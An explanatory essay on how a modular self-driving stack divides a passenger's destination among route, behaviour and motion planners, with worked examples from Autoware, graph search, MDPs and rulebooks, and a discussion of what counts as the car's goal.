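# Where the goal is in a self-driving car: route, behaviour and motion planners

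## What a driving stack is and what it could mean for it to have a goal

A driving stack is the software in a self-driving car that turns sensor readings and a requested destination into steering, throttle and brake commands. Many stacks are modular, which means they are built from separate components that each pass a defined output to the next. That output may be a route, a manoeuvre, a path, or a trajectory (a path with a time attached to every point). The first component in this chain receives the passenger's destination, but the steering component may have no record of it, only a curve to track for the next few seconds.

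This makes it hard to say what the car's goal is. Philosophers and AI researchers who study agents tend to describe an agent by its goal, or by a utility function that ranks the outcomes it could bring about. A modular stack contains a stored destination, several formulas that score routes or trajectories, and many fixed rules. Whether any of these counts as the car's goal depends partly on how the software works and partly on what we mean by "goal".

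### The four layers

*A Survey of Motion Planning and Control Techniques for Self-driving Urban Vehicles* (Paden, Čáp and colleagues, 2016) describes the decision-making system of a typical self-driving car as a hierarchy of four components, but warns that the borders between the levels are blurred and vary between designs. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) still calls the sequence of route, behaviour and trajectory planning widely adopted.

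The route planner treats the road network as a graph in which each road segment has a numerical weight for driving along it. It searches for the connected series of segments with the lowest total weight between the car's position and the destination, and outputs a sequence of waypoints. The calculation does not include other traffic in real time, so a lorry in the next lane does not affect it.

The behaviour layer chooses a manoeuvre that makes progress along the route and obeys the rules of the road. It uses the waypoints and the vehicles, obstacles and signs that the sensors have detected to choose between manoeuvres such as following the lane, changing lane and crossing a junction. At a stop line, it commands a stop, monitors the other road users, and lets the car proceed when its turn comes.

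The motion optimiser converts the chosen manoeuvre into an exact path and speed. The result must be physically drivable, comfortable for the passenger, and clear of the obstacles the sensors have detected. Paden and colleagues also list planners that search a graph or grow a tree of reachable positions, but a common approach is to minimise a formula over the next few seconds. That time, or the distance the car covers in it, is the planning horizon.

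The feedback controller compares the car's actual position with its planned position on the trajectory, and adjusts the steering, throttle and brakes to reduce the difference. The two differ partly because the planner's model of the vehicle is never quite accurate.

In Paden and colleagues' diagram of this hierarchy, the user's destination goes only to the route planner. The controller gets a reference path or trajectory and an estimate of the vehicle's state, so it needs no record of the station and would track a curve leading to the harbour in the same way. A manufacturer could pass the destination further down, but the scheme doesn't require it.

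Computing time explains much of the division. A road graph can have millions of segments, and computers usually can't solve the motion planning problem exactly, so designers avoid solving both at once several times a second. Hu and colleagues consider a merged behaviour and trajectory planner ideal, but concede that it would create a complex optimisation problem that computers solve inefficiently, which is why working systems use rules to simplify the lower level.

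Molina (2026), in *What Is an Intelligent System?*, describes the same arrangement as two agents. Agent A plans the route and supervises the trip, and agent B operates the driving mechanisms. The passenger is the user of A, and A is the user of B, because A requests trajectories and speeds from B much as the passenger requests a destination from A. Each agent does part of the translation from a coarse request, such as "Take me to the airport", to fine-grained actions such as braking and steering. Molina adds that the developer decides where one agent ends and the next begins, as a convenience for design and analysis. If that is right, B's task is to follow whatever trajectory A last requested, and anyone who asks about "the car's" goal is already assuming a boundary that someone has drawn around A and B together.

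### Costs, constraints and utilities

A cost function is a formula that gives each candidate plan a number, where lower is better. Hu and colleagues write the usual form of the trajectory problem as a sum over N steps:

minimise J₁(x₁, u₁) + J₂(x₂, u₂) + … + J_N(x_N)

Here x is the vehicle's state at a given step (for instance, its position and speed), u is the control applied at that step, and J is the cost. The optimiser cannot choose states freely, because a model of the vehicle's dynamics determines each state from the previous state and control. The sum includes no destination unless an engineer writes one into J, and even the last term scores only the state where the plan ends, at the planning horizon.

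The same problem also has hard constraints, which a plan must meet however much they worsen its score. States and controls must stay within upper and lower limits, and every state must lie in collision-free space. A penalty, by contrast, can be traded against other terms. Suppose that crossing a solid line would save a car 40 points of delay. If the penalty for crossing is 30, the best plan crosses. If the penalty is 50, the best plan stays in lane, but it would cross to save 60 points of delay. A hard constraint would rule out crossing however long the delay. However, the optimiser may then find no admissible plan, and another part of the stack has to supply one.

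A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers and gambles with higher expected numbers. Course notes from UMBC contrast this with a goal, which only divides states into good and bad. A utility function gives every state a real number and so allows for degrees. Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that these numbers have meaning only through the preferences they express. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if an agent's preferences over gambles satisfy certain axioms, they fix its utility function only up to a change of scale and zero point, like the change from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

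There are two problems with treating the negative of the motion optimiser's cost function as the car's utility function. First, the cost function scores predicted plans inside a model, whereas the agent in the definition has preferences over what actually happens. Second, a function that picks the best plan may not determine an attitude to risk. Suppose one plan has a certain cost of 3 and another has an even chance of costing 0 or 5. The second plan is better on average, at 2.5 against 3. If every cost is squared, the first plan scores 9 and the second averages 12.5, so the first is now better. But squaring makes no difference to an optimiser that attaches one predicted cost to each plan, because the lowest cost is still the lowest after squaring. The code of such an optimiser is therefore consistent with both utility functions.

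### Four senses of "the car's goal"

A represented goal is a target that a system stores explicitly and reads when it makes decisions. The clearest example is the destination in the route planner. Abel and Ho take goals to be representations that control behaviour and combine flexibly with knowledge about the world, which separates them from habits. They illustrate this with experiments in which the water in a rat's maze is moved. A rat that soon stops running to the old spot had a goal, while one that keeps running there had a habit. There is a similar difference when a passenger changes the destination mid-trip. The route planner produces a new route at once, while the feedback controller keeps steering along the old curve until the layers above it send a new one.

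The optimised objective is the function that a component minimises or maximises when it runs. A stack typically has more than one, since the route planner minimises the cost of road segments and the motion optimiser minimises the cost of a short trajectory. The two functions use different inputs and may have different units.

An attributed goal is the one that best predicts a system's behaviour, whether or not anything inside the system represents it. For example, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade AI systems on autonomy, impact, generality and the complexity of their goals. They credit a Waymo robotaxi with one main goal, safe transport to the destination, and with subgoals that include route planning, obstacle avoidance and compliance with traffic rules. This describes the vehicle's behaviour well and suits their purpose of helping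 regulators compare systems, but it doesn't describe the code. In the layered design above, the route planner runs first and passes on waypoints, and no master component represents "safe transport" and invokes route planning as a means to it.

The designers' purpose is what the people who built or operate the system want it to achieve. Molina defines rational action by a performance measure set outside the system, as part of its specification. For a car, the measure might be travel time, perhaps combined with safety, comfort, fuel and tolls. A company can judge its cars by that measure although no component computes it for the whole trip. Developers also build in aims that override the passenger's, so a car will refuse a request to ignore traffic laws. The passenger has a separate purpose, which may never reach the software. Someone who wants to catch the 9:10 train enters the station as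 the destination, and if the railway cancels the train, the car still drives to the station.

A simple thermostat set to 21 °C shows how much the four senses of "goal" can differ. The stored number is a represented goal. The thermostat has no optimised objective, because it switches the heater on or off by comparing the measured temperature with the stored one, without scoring any alternatives. An observer would attribute to it the goal of keeping the room at 21 °C, and would predict its behaviour well until somebody put a lamp beside the sensor. The lamp would warm the sensor, so the heater would stay off while the room cooled, and "keep the sensor at 21 °C" would become the better prediction. The manufacturer's purpose was a comfortable room at an affordable price, which the lamp defeats even though the thermostat is working correctly.

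A controller could replace the switch and minimise (T − 21)² + 0.8T, where T is the room temperature in °C and the second term stands for fuel. The represented goal would still be 21, but the optimised objective is lowest at 20.6, and an observer who saw only the room would attribute a goal of 20.6. A frost guard may have no stored number at all, only a metal strip that bends at a fixed temperature and closes a circuit. Attributing to it the goal "keep the pipes from freezing" still predicts its behaviour very well. If the shape of the strip counted as representing the temperature, nearly everything with a threshold would have a represented goal, and the term would no longer distinguish a route planner from a fuse.

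### Goals that end and preferences that do not

The destination also differs from the car's other aims because it is what Molina calls an achievement goal, which the system drops once the car arrives. A thermostat has a maintenance goal, a condition it continues to preserve after first reaching it. Molina treats preferences, such as keeping the trip short or the ride smooth, as a separate category. They rank courses of action, and the system never finishes satisfying them.

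A car needs both kinds of goal. "Arrive at the station" gives no reason to choose one way of arriving over another, so by itself it permits a long detour. A standing preference for smoothness and low risk is not enough by itself either, because the smoothest and safest trajectory is usually to stay parked. Engineers have to add something that penalises standing still, such as a term for lost time, a target speed or a reference point further along the road. The motion optimiser need not hold the destination, so the destination has to be translated into a form it can use. Much of the behaviour that looks like wanting to arrive depends on how well that translation works.

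### The debate of 2012

The question of whether a self-driving car has a utility function came up in a debate about the dangers of superhuman AI. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, an essay on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he then helped to run, would not recommend a non-profit concerned with those dangers. One of his objections was that the institute assumed an advanced AI would be an agent maximising a utility function, and ignored the possibility of a tool that only calculates and displays an answer. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes on distance and likely traffic and shows the best one. He argued that no "parameter to be maximized" drives its operations as a whole, though he granted that one could fit a utility function to its actions, "as to any set of actions". In the terms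 above, he denied that the whole package has an optimised objective. He accepted that it has an attributed one, but thought this unimportant because the same is true of any set of actions.

Another contributor to the forum applied the point to cars, arguing that working software of this kind consists of a mathematical function and a solver that finds the input that gives the highest or lowest value. The function can have two stages, f(x) = h(g(x)), where g simulates the world after action x and h computes the worth of the result. For a car, f might combine risk, discomfort and time along a path in a driving simulator. The utility functions discussed on the forum seemed fundamentally different to this contributor. They ranged over the real world and people stated them in natural language, and the contributor doubted that anyone could define them from the bottom up. It might then be impossible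 to describe a self-driving car in the forum's vocabulary.

Some people replied that robot cars are obviously agents, because you can tell one to come here and take you there and it does so without further help. One participant concluded that a useful utility function can be mundane, such as finding a fast route from A to B while keeping the chance of leaving the road or hitting someone low. Another argued that "wanting" has a clearer meaning for an architecture built around maximising a function than for a neural network, and that grander utility functions are vague only because work on them is unfinished.

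A related thread, *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, opens with the proposal that an agent has its own goals while a tool has goals set by someone else. Other participants disagreed, arguing that the difference is whether the system reports its plan or carries it out. A system asked "What's the quickest route to my house?" reports a route, while one told "Take me to my house" drives there, and the speaker sets the goal in both cases. This seems right for cars, because a destination typed in by a passenger still controls the route. If goals set by someone else didn't count, few engineered systems could have one.

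Both sides were partly right, though they were often using "goal" in different senses. That a car carries out "take me there" unaided is good evidence for an attributed goal, but it does not establish which functions the software minimises. The difference between a function over simulated paths and a function over the world matters in practice. If the sensors miss a lorry, for example, a trajectory straight through it can have a very low cost. But this does not show that the vocabulary of utility is useless for cars, since a score inside a model may still track what happens on the road when the model is good. Neither side raised a different problem with the mundane utility function, which is that it combines tasks a modular stack divides between layers. The route planner handles "find a fast route from A to B", and "without hitting anyone" is mostly left to the layers below it, so the software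 may contain no single function that covers both.

### A lorry in the exit lane

An example helps to distinguish the senses of "goal". A car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) in the middle lane of a road. Its route to the station takes an exit 300 metres ahead, and a slow lorry is in the exit lane. Missing the exit would add 60 seconds to the trip.

At a constant speed, the car has 20 seconds to move over. It can speed up and move over ahead of the lorry, slow down and move over behind it, or stay in its lane and take the longer route. A human driver would weigh the minute lost on the longer route against a tight lane change, probably without noticing.

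The stack divides that judgement among its layers. The route planner represents the station as a goal and the exit as a waypoint on the way to it. The behaviour layer receives the waypoint and the lorry's position, and determines whether the car changes lanes. Suppose the motion optimiser plans eight seconds ahead, which is 120 metres at this speed. For the next 12 seconds, the exit lies beyond the end of every trajectory it evaluates, so any preference for the exit lane has to come from the manoeuvre it has received or from a cost that someone designed to stand in for the route.

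If the car missed the exit, the route planner would compute a new route from the car's new position. The station would still be the destination, but the exit would no longer be part of the plan. An observer who saw the car brake and tuck in behind the lorry might say it wanted the exit. If the car had driven past instead, the observer might have called it cautious, though the stored destination was the same in both cases. The operator presumably wants a prompt trip and no hard braking beside a lorry, and would have some view about how much of one to give up for the other. To act on that view, the software needs to measure the minute's delay and the manoeuvre in a common unit. The 60 seconds are the difference between two route costs, and neither cost takes the lorry into account.

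## How the route planner turns a passenger's destination into a route

A search over a map produces both of those route costs, and it needs a more exact target than "the station". The published design of Autoware, an open-source platform for self-driving software, is detailed enough for us to follow a destination from the passenger's request to the last components that read it.

### From a name to a position

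Autoware's components exchange data through ROS, the Robot Operating System, and a trip request arrives as a *SetWaypointRoute* message. It contains a goal pose (a position and a heading), any waypoints on the way, an identifier, and a flag that permits the software to modify the goal. The message doesn't contain the word "station", so an app or a dispatcher's server first has to pick a point at the station, and it could pick the taxi bay or the wrong side of the tracks.

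Autoware calls its route planner the mission planner. Its goal pose is the position and heading the car should have at the passenger's destination. According to Autoware's *Mission Planner*, the planner rejects a goal pose if the heading differs too much from the lane's direction, or if the car's outline at that pose would extend beyond the mapped lanes. It then looks up the lanes closest to the car and to the goal.

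### Searching the road graph

In the simplest road graph, each node is a junction and each edge is a stretch of road that a car can drive in one direction. *Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) presents Dijkstra's algorithm and A*, two algorithms for finding the route with the lowest total edge weight through such a graph.

Five nodes are enough to show how the search works. The car from the lorry example is at Start, 20 seconds before the junction where the exit leaves the main road. The weights are driving times in seconds:

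- Start to Exit: 20
- Exit to Market (taking the exit): 400
- Exit to Ring (staying on the main road): 240
- Ring to Market: 250
- Market to Station: 180
- Ring to Station: 400

For each node, Dijkstra's algorithm stores the lowest cost found so far for reaching it from the start, and the previous node on that path. The start node begins with a cost of 0 and all others with infinity. At each step, the algorithm takes the unfinished node with the lowest cost, marks it as finished, and checks whether continuing from there reaches any neighbour at a lower cost than the one stored.

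| Step | Node finished | Cost | Effect on other nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | 0 | Exit becomes 20 |
| 2 | Exit | 20 | Ring becomes 260, Market becomes 420 |
| 3 | Ring | 260 | Station becomes 660; Market stays at 420, since 260 + 250 is worse |
| 4 | Market | 420 | Station drops from 660 to 600 |
| 5 | Station | 600 | The search ends |

Reading the stored nodes backwards from Station gives Market, Exit and Start. This is route A, which takes 600 seconds. Route B stays on the main road through Ring and takes 660 seconds. The algorithm found route B first and replaced it with route A one step later.

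The search can stop at Station because no weight is negative. In a larger graph, every unfinished node would have a total weight of at least 600 by then, and driving on from it could not lower that total. Lanelet2, the map library that Autoware uses for routing, does not allow negative weights for any road or lane change, as ROS's *Class RoutingCost* specifies. Its graph is finer than the one above. Each node is a lanelet, a short piece of a single lane, and each edge leads to the next lanelet or to one in the lane alongside.

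In Dijkstra's algorithm, the destination only determines when the search stops. Without that test, the same run would find the fastest route to every node it could reach. A* also uses the destination to choose which node to explore next, by adding an estimate of the remaining travel time to the time taken to reach each node and exploring the node with the lowest total first. If the estimates are 150 seconds from Market and 350 from Ring, Market scores 570 and Ring scores 610, so A* explores Market first, reaches Station at 600, and never explores Ring. A* still finds the fastest route as long as the estimates are never too high.

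### Edge weights as preferences

The passenger chooses the destination, but engineers usually set the edge weights the planner uses to compare routes. Lanelet2 comes with two modules for calculating these weights, one based on distance and one on travel time, and developers can write others. In ROS's *Class RoutingCostTravelTime*, the time for each lanelet is based on the speed limit or the vehicle's top speed, whichever is lower, and each lane change adds a fixed amount. The 600 seconds for route A would therefore be the time on an empty road.

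Suppose the engineers convert time into general cost units at 0.2 units per second. Route A then costs 600 × 0.2 = 120 units and route B costs 660 × 0.2 = 132, so the planner picks route A. It would do so at any positive rate. The rate starts to matter once the weights include something besides time. If the engineers add a charge of 15 units for a toll on the exit road, route A costs 135 and the planner picks route B. At 0.3 units per second, route A costs 195 with the toll and route B costs 198, so the planner picks route A. The rate therefore determines how much delay the planner will accept to avoid the toll, which is up to 75 seconds at the lower rate and 50 at the higher one.

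Working software uses penalties like these. The default cost function in NVIDIA's *DriveWorks SDK Reference*, the manual for a driving software toolkit, minimises driving time and counts each lane change as ten seconds of driving. With that penalty, route A would still beat route B if it needed five more lane changes, but would lose if it needed seven. PTV Group's traffic software uses a weighted sum of travel time, distance and costs specific to each road link, and lets users choose the weights for each type of vehicle.

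The division between what the passenger chooses and what the engineers choose can vary. The mapping company HERE lets developers define penalties for toll roads, motorways and ferries. If an app offered one of these as a "no ferries" switch, the passenger would be setting an edge weight as well as a destination. Edge weights can also account for comfort, through a penalty for speed bumps or sharp bends. But these are permanent features of a road, and penalties for them don't affect how hard the car brakes behind a lorry.

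The route planner penalises some roads and excludes others entirely. According to the ROS package summary for Lanelet2, cost modules influence which path the search prefers, while traffic rules for the particular type of vehicle determine which paths are possible. A developer can also forbid a connection by giving it infinite cost, though the library's documentation recommends using the traffic rules for this. The route planner therefore has both penalties and hard constraints, as the motion optimiser does, but applies them to roads instead of trajectories.

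### What the planner passes on

Autoware's *Planning component design* describes the finished route as a list of lane identifiers from the map. Each section of the route lists a preferred lane and all the neighbouring lanes in the same direction. The section before the exit, for example, would list the middle lane and the exit lane, with the exit lane marked as preferred. The route doesn't include the shapes of the lanes, so any component that needs them has to look them up in the map.

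ROS's *LaneletRoute* defines the route message as a header, a start pose, a goal pose, the lane segments, an identifier, and a flag for whether the software may modify the goal. Any component that receives the message could therefore read the destination.

Most of the driving doesn't depend on the destination. Autoware's *Path Generator*, a simple component for turning routes into paths, finds the lanelet nearest the car, collects the lanelets within a set distance behind and ahead, and joins their centre lines. If the station is eight kilometres away, moving the destination one street over doesn't change that path. The controller, which comes later, receives a trajectory of poses, speeds and accelerations, usually ten seconds long.

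Pulling over at the kerb is an exception, because a module in the behaviour layer reads the goal pose itself. Autoware's *Goal Planner design* describes this module, which takes over near the end of the trip. By default it draws a smooth path to the exact pose requested. If the trip request allows modification, the module starts about 100 metres before the goal and searches for free kerb space at two-metre intervals, up to 20 metres before and after the requested point. It discards places too close to parked cars and, with the default settings, ranks the rest first by how few obstacles the car would have to steer around on the way.

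The module ranks places with equally few obstacles by their distance along the road from the original spot plus 40 times their sideways distance from it, with the lowest score first. A space ten metres further along with no sideways shift scores 10, so it ranks ahead of a space two metres along and a quarter of a metre sideways, which scores 12. The passenger asked for neither space, and the choice depends on the sideways weight, which an engineer set in a parameter file.

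Parking areas are another exception. Lane identifiers are of little use in open space, so Autoware has a separate parking planner that reads the goal pose and searches for a path to it. Its cost function has weights for curves, reversing and changes of direction. At least three components therefore read the destination during a trip, and each uses a different formula to choose the way there.

### Replacing the destination

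The trip request has no field for the sender's role. A passenger's app, a dispatcher's server and a remote operator with access to the interface would all send the same fields, and the planner would treat their requests alike. Any rule about who may redirect the car therefore has to be in the app or the company's servers. A company can also replace Autoware's mission planning with its own fleet management system, and the route search might then run outside the car.

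Autoware's *Routing* describes the states a route passes through. The route starts as unset, and a request changes it to set. When the car arrives, the state changes to arrived, and by default the software switches the car's operating mode to stop. Somebody then has to clear the old route before setting a new one. While the car is driving itself, a request to clear the route fails, though a request to change it can succeed.

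Between trips, the planner has no destination and waits for a request. If a robotaxi heads for a busy district after dropping off a passenger, a human or automated dispatcher has sent it a new goal. Autoware's routes can include points to pass through but not intermediate stops. To take a parent to the school and then to the office, the application has to store the plan and submit the two trips one after the other.

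Autoware's documentation lists three cases that require a new route during a trip:

- someone changes the destination
- an emergency manoeuvre needs a route to the road shoulder
- the kerb module moves the goal to a place outside the current route

The emergency route takes priority over the normal one. Once the emergency route has been cleared, the software tries to return to the normal route, so the passenger's destination isn't lost. The software also checks that the car is far enough from the point where the new route diverges. If the developers set that margin at ten seconds, a car travelling at 15 metres per second would need to be at least 150 metres away.

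The mission planner ignores other vehicles, pedestrians and roadworks, so it computes the route when the request arrives and keeps it until another request replaces it. The ROS page for the September 2026 release of the package has the same description. If a crash closes the road through Market two minutes after the request, the stored route still goes through Market. The planner also doesn't reroute by itself when the car misses an exit. The lorry example assumed a planner that starts again from the car's new position, as a phone's navigation app does, but in Autoware another component or a person would have to trigger that.

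### Is the car's goal here?

If "goal" means a represented goal, there is a good case that the car's goal is in the route planner, which stores the destination and finds a different route to it when the start or the map changes. The route planner is also hard to do without. When a developer replaces Autoware's rule-based planner with a learned one, mission planning, which is Autoware's name for route planning, still runs.

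Like the tool in Karnofsky's 2012 essay, the route planner calculates an answer but does not act on it. The same search could run on a phone that shows the driver the route as a blue line, so whatever makes the car more of an agent than the phone must come from the components that act on the route.

Those components also determine most of what a passenger or a pedestrian would care about. Two cars could have the same destination and the same list of lanes, yet one could give a cyclist two metres of room while the other gave half a metre. The route planner doesn't affect this, because its graph contains no cyclists. It also doesn't fully determine where the trip ends if the kerb module may move the goal. I think it is fair to say that the route planner holds the destination, but "the car's goal" normally suggests something that also governs the driving.

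The lorry example shows how little of the planner's calculations reaches the rest of the car. The search calculated a cost of 120 units for route A and, for one step, also held the 132 for route B, but the route message has no field for either number. The layers below have the map and could run their own search, but the message itself indicates only that the exit lane is preferred, not that missing it would add 12 units.

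## How the behaviour layer chooses manoeuvres

The behaviour layer in Autoware decides what to do about the lorry by combining the route with the traffic rules in the map, the positions of other road users and the state of each traffic light. Its main output is a rough path of points about a metre apart, each with a position and a speed, plus left and right boundaries for the motion optimiser. A lane change is a path that crosses into the next lane, and a stop is a point where the speed is zero. Developers can require a human operator to approve lane changes or entry into a junction.

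Alipour Sormoli, Koufos and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hybrid Motion Planning Methods for Automated Driving Systems*, separate decisions that follow from traffic regulations or the route from decisions about when and how to carry out a manoeuvre. A stop sign determines whether the car must stop, and the route determines which exit it takes. Whether to move ahead of a lorry or behind it depends on the traffic and on which trajectories the car can drive. Developers can program that choice in several ways, only some of which give the behaviour layer an objective to optimise.

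### State machines

A finite state machine is a program that is always in one state from a fixed list, and changes state when a specified condition becomes true. Most teams used one in the 2007 Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless cars in traffic, run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Here is a small one for a junction where the car has a stop sign and the traffic on the main road doesn't:

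| State | Command | Condition for leaving | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow lane | Drive along the lane | The stop line is less than 50 m ahead | Approach |
| Approach | Slow down and stop at the line | The car has stopped at the line | Wait |
| Wait | Stay stopped | Cars that stopped earlier have gone, and no car on the main road is less than 7 s away | Cross |
| Cross | Drive through the junction | The car has left the junction | Follow lane |

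Several times a second, the program tests the condition for its current state. Suppose the self-driving car stops while another car is already waiting at the opposite stop line. The first part of the Wait condition is false, so the self-driving car waits. The other car leaves, but a van on the main road is 60 metres away and travelling at 10 metres per second. It will arrive in six seconds, so the self-driving car still waits. After the van passes, the next vehicle is 90 metres, or nine seconds, away, so the state changes to Cross.

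This machine has no quantity to maximise. It treats a gap of eight seconds exactly like a gap of thirty, and it never compares crossing now with crossing later. If every gap were six seconds long, the car would wait indefinitely. The machine doesn't store the destination either, since the path through the junction comes from the route.

Someone had to weigh delay against risk to choose seven seconds. Stanford's car in the Urban Challenge, Junior, was too cautious in the qualifying rounds, so the team lowered its thresholds for merging. During the race, Junior turned left in front of a robot travelling at 20 miles per hour, leaving so small a gap that the safety drivers paused the other vehicle. The team had accepted more risk for less delay when it lowered the thresholds, but the merging test itself did not weigh the two.

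A state machine can also select rules for another component to apply. In *Situational Reasoning for Road Driving in an Urban Environment*, Du Toit, Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe one that ran on Alice, the California Institute of Technology's entry. It identified the current driving situation so that the system could apply the right traffic rules.

State machines are appealing because engineers can read them and check each transition. In *Design Space of Behaviour Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Ilievski, Sedwards and colleagues (2019) say that state machines offer predictable behaviour and safety guarantees within a limited domain. However, they doubt that state machines can cope with noisy sensor data on real roads, and note that complex traffic requires very many rules and transitions.

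### Arbitration between modules

Another design gives each concern its own module and uses an arbiter to combine the modules' proposals. Autoware has separate modules for crosswalks, traffic lights, stop lines and many other features, and developers can switch each one on or off. By default, the crosswalk module is on and the speed bump module is off. Developers can make the car slow down for bumps by switching that module on, without revising a formula for good driving.

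The simplest arbiters use a fixed priority or take the most restrictive proposal. If a crosswalk module proposes a stop in 30 metres and a traffic light module proposes one in 45, the car stops in 30. The arbiter chooses the shorter distance without evaluating how good either outcome would be.

Arbitration by voting is different. Suppose three modules score each option for dealing with the lorry from 0 to 10, and the arbiter chooses the option with the highest weighted sum:

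| | Stay in lane | Move ahead of lorry | Move behind lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Spacing | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| Comfort | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Sum with equal weights | 19 | 19 | 22 |
| Sum with spacing counted three times | 37 | 25 | 36 |

With equal weights the car moves in behind the lorry, but with the extra weight on spacing it stays in its lane and misses the exit. The arbiter optimises an objective, the weighted sum, that none of the modules contains. This objective can change during a trip. In the architecture of Sting Racing, another Urban Challenge team, the arbiter set its weights according to the car's current action.

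### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a model of a series of choices whose results are partly a matter of chance. It has an explicit measure of success, called the reward. For the lane change before the exit, its parts could be:

- **States:** the car's lane, speed and distance from the exit, and the lorry's position and speed.
- **Actions:** stay in lane, move ahead of the lorry, or move in behind it.
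- **Transitions:** the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. For example, the lorry may leave a gap or close it.
- **Reward:** 1 for reaching the exit lane before the exit, minus a penalty λ if anyone has to brake hard.

A policy assigns an action to every state. The software looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

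In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the software cannot observe the whole state, so it assigns a probability to each possible state and updates these as evidence comes in. Suppose the hidden part is the lorry driver's temperament, and the software gives a 70 per cent chance that the driver is patient. Moving ahead always reaches the exit lane, but it causes hard braking 10 per cent of the time with a patient driver and 60 per cent with an impatient one. The overall chance of hard braking is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25, so the expected reward is 1 − 0.25λ. Moving in behind succeeds 90 per cent of the time and causes hard braking 5 per cent of the time, so its expected reward is 0.9 − 0.05λ. Staying in lane earns 0.

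If λ is 1, moving in behind has an expected reward of 0.85, against 0.75 for moving ahead. If λ is below 0.5, moving ahead is better, and if it is above 18, staying in lane is best. Suppose λ is 1 and the lorry lets a gap open, which patient drivers do 80 per cent of the time and impatient ones 10 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the driver is patient rises to 0.56 / 0.59, or about 95 per cent. With this new estimate and the same reward function, the expected reward for moving ahead rises to about 0.875, so the car now moves ahead.

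Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, tested a harder version in simulation. A car had to cross from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane motorway within 1,000 metres. Every 0.75 seconds it chose from up to ten actions, which combined changes of speed with changes of lane and included an emergency braking option. The reward for each step was

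R = G − λ(B + W)

where G is 1 if the car is in the target lane within the distance limit, B is 1 if any vehicle brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared, and W is 1 if any vehicle is travelling below 15 metres per second. Each is otherwise 0. The software removed actions that would lead to a crash before comparing the rest, so avoiding crashes was a hard constraint and the reward didn't have to cover it.

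The comparison used 5,000 simulations for each planner at each of several values of λ. A planner that treated differences between drivers as pure chance reached the target lane in at most 80 per cent of runs at any value of λ. One that assumed every driver was average reached it often but caused many unsafe situations. Compared with these two, the POMDP planner typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by 50 per cent. The simulated drivers in this comparison followed the same behaviour models that the planner used to predict them, so the gain on real roads could be smaller.

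Of these designs, this one has the clearest optimised objective. The software averages rewards over uncertain outcomes, so the sizes of the rewards affect how much risk it accepts. This isn't true of an optimiser that assigns each plan a single predicted cost. But the reward doesn't include the destination, so reaching the target lane earns 1 whether missing it would add a minute or half an hour to the trip, unless an engineer scales the reward to match the delay.

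A network can also learn to estimate the total future reward of each action by practising in a simulator. In *Behavior Planning at Urban Intersections through Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Qiao, Schneider and Dolan (2020) trained a system this way on left turns across oncoming traffic. The reward penalised delay, jerky driving, unsafe situations and collisions. The system completed 98.8 per cent of the turns, against 51.6 per cent for a rule based on time to collision. The rule used a single threshold in dense traffic, so a more elaborate set of rules might have done better. When the trained network drives, it doesn't need the reward formula. It picks the action with the highest estimate, so the objective it optimises is its own estimate of future reward, which may be wrong.

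### Rulebooks

An engineer using a weighted reward has to decide how much delay to accept to avoid one hard brake. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method that can leave such trade-offs undecided, which they used on nuTonomy's cars. A rule is a function that scores how badly each possible outcome violates it, with zero meaning full compliance. A rulebook is a set of rules with a priority order that may leave some pairs unranked.

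Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less. Suppose the first rule below has the highest priority, and the other two are unranked relative to each other:

| Rule | Violation if the car moves ahead of the lorry | Violation if it stays in lane |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions | 0 | 0 |
| Don't make others brake hard (m/s² above a comfortable limit) | 1.5 | 0 |
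| Follow the route (seconds of delay) | 0 | 60 |

Moving ahead is worse on braking, staying in lane is worse on delay, and no higher rule favours either manoeuvre, so the rulebook doesn't rank them. This is different from a tie, because shortening the delay to 50 seconds would break a tie but would still leave these two unranked.

If the engineers rank braking above delay, the car stays in its lane. It would stay even if the lorry had to brake only 0.1 m/s² above the limit and the detour took an hour, because a lower rule matters only when the options tie on the higher ones. To allow a trade-off, the engineers can give the two rules equal rank and combine them in a weighted sum. With weights of 0.2 per second of delay and 10 per m/s² of braking above the limit, moving ahead has a penalty of 15 and staying has a penalty of 12, so the car stays. If the detour took 90 seconds, the penalty for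 staying would be 18 and the car would move ahead.

Censi and colleagues say that leaving pairs of outcomes unranked gives developers freedom over details that the people who wrote the specification don't care about. But the unranked outcomes may also be ones that people care about a great deal and couldn't agree how to rank. In either case, developers add priorities until every pair is ranked, and the finished car's planner uses that complete ranking to choose trajectories. A regulator could therefore approve a rulebook and still leave the decision about the lorry to a programmer.

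Rulebooks also have no hard constraints. If every outcome is terrible, the car still has to choose one, so a collision rule might measure the kinetic energy transferred to people and favour the slower impact. In another example, the rule against collisions that would be the car's fault ranks above the rule against other collisions, so the car hits an obstacle in its own lane instead of swerving into an oncoming vehicle. With a strict ranking, it would do this even if the collision in its own lane were far more severe, which seems a good reason to be careful about which rules go at the top.

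### From the station to a lane request

The route's preferred lane and the map together amount to an instruction to be in the exit lane within 300 metres. Autoware has a lane change module that plans a path into the lane the route requires. The behaviour layer therefore represents a goal, but only a local one. The goal would be the same if the passenger were going to a hospital beyond the same exit, and the layer can drop it as soon as the car is in the lane.

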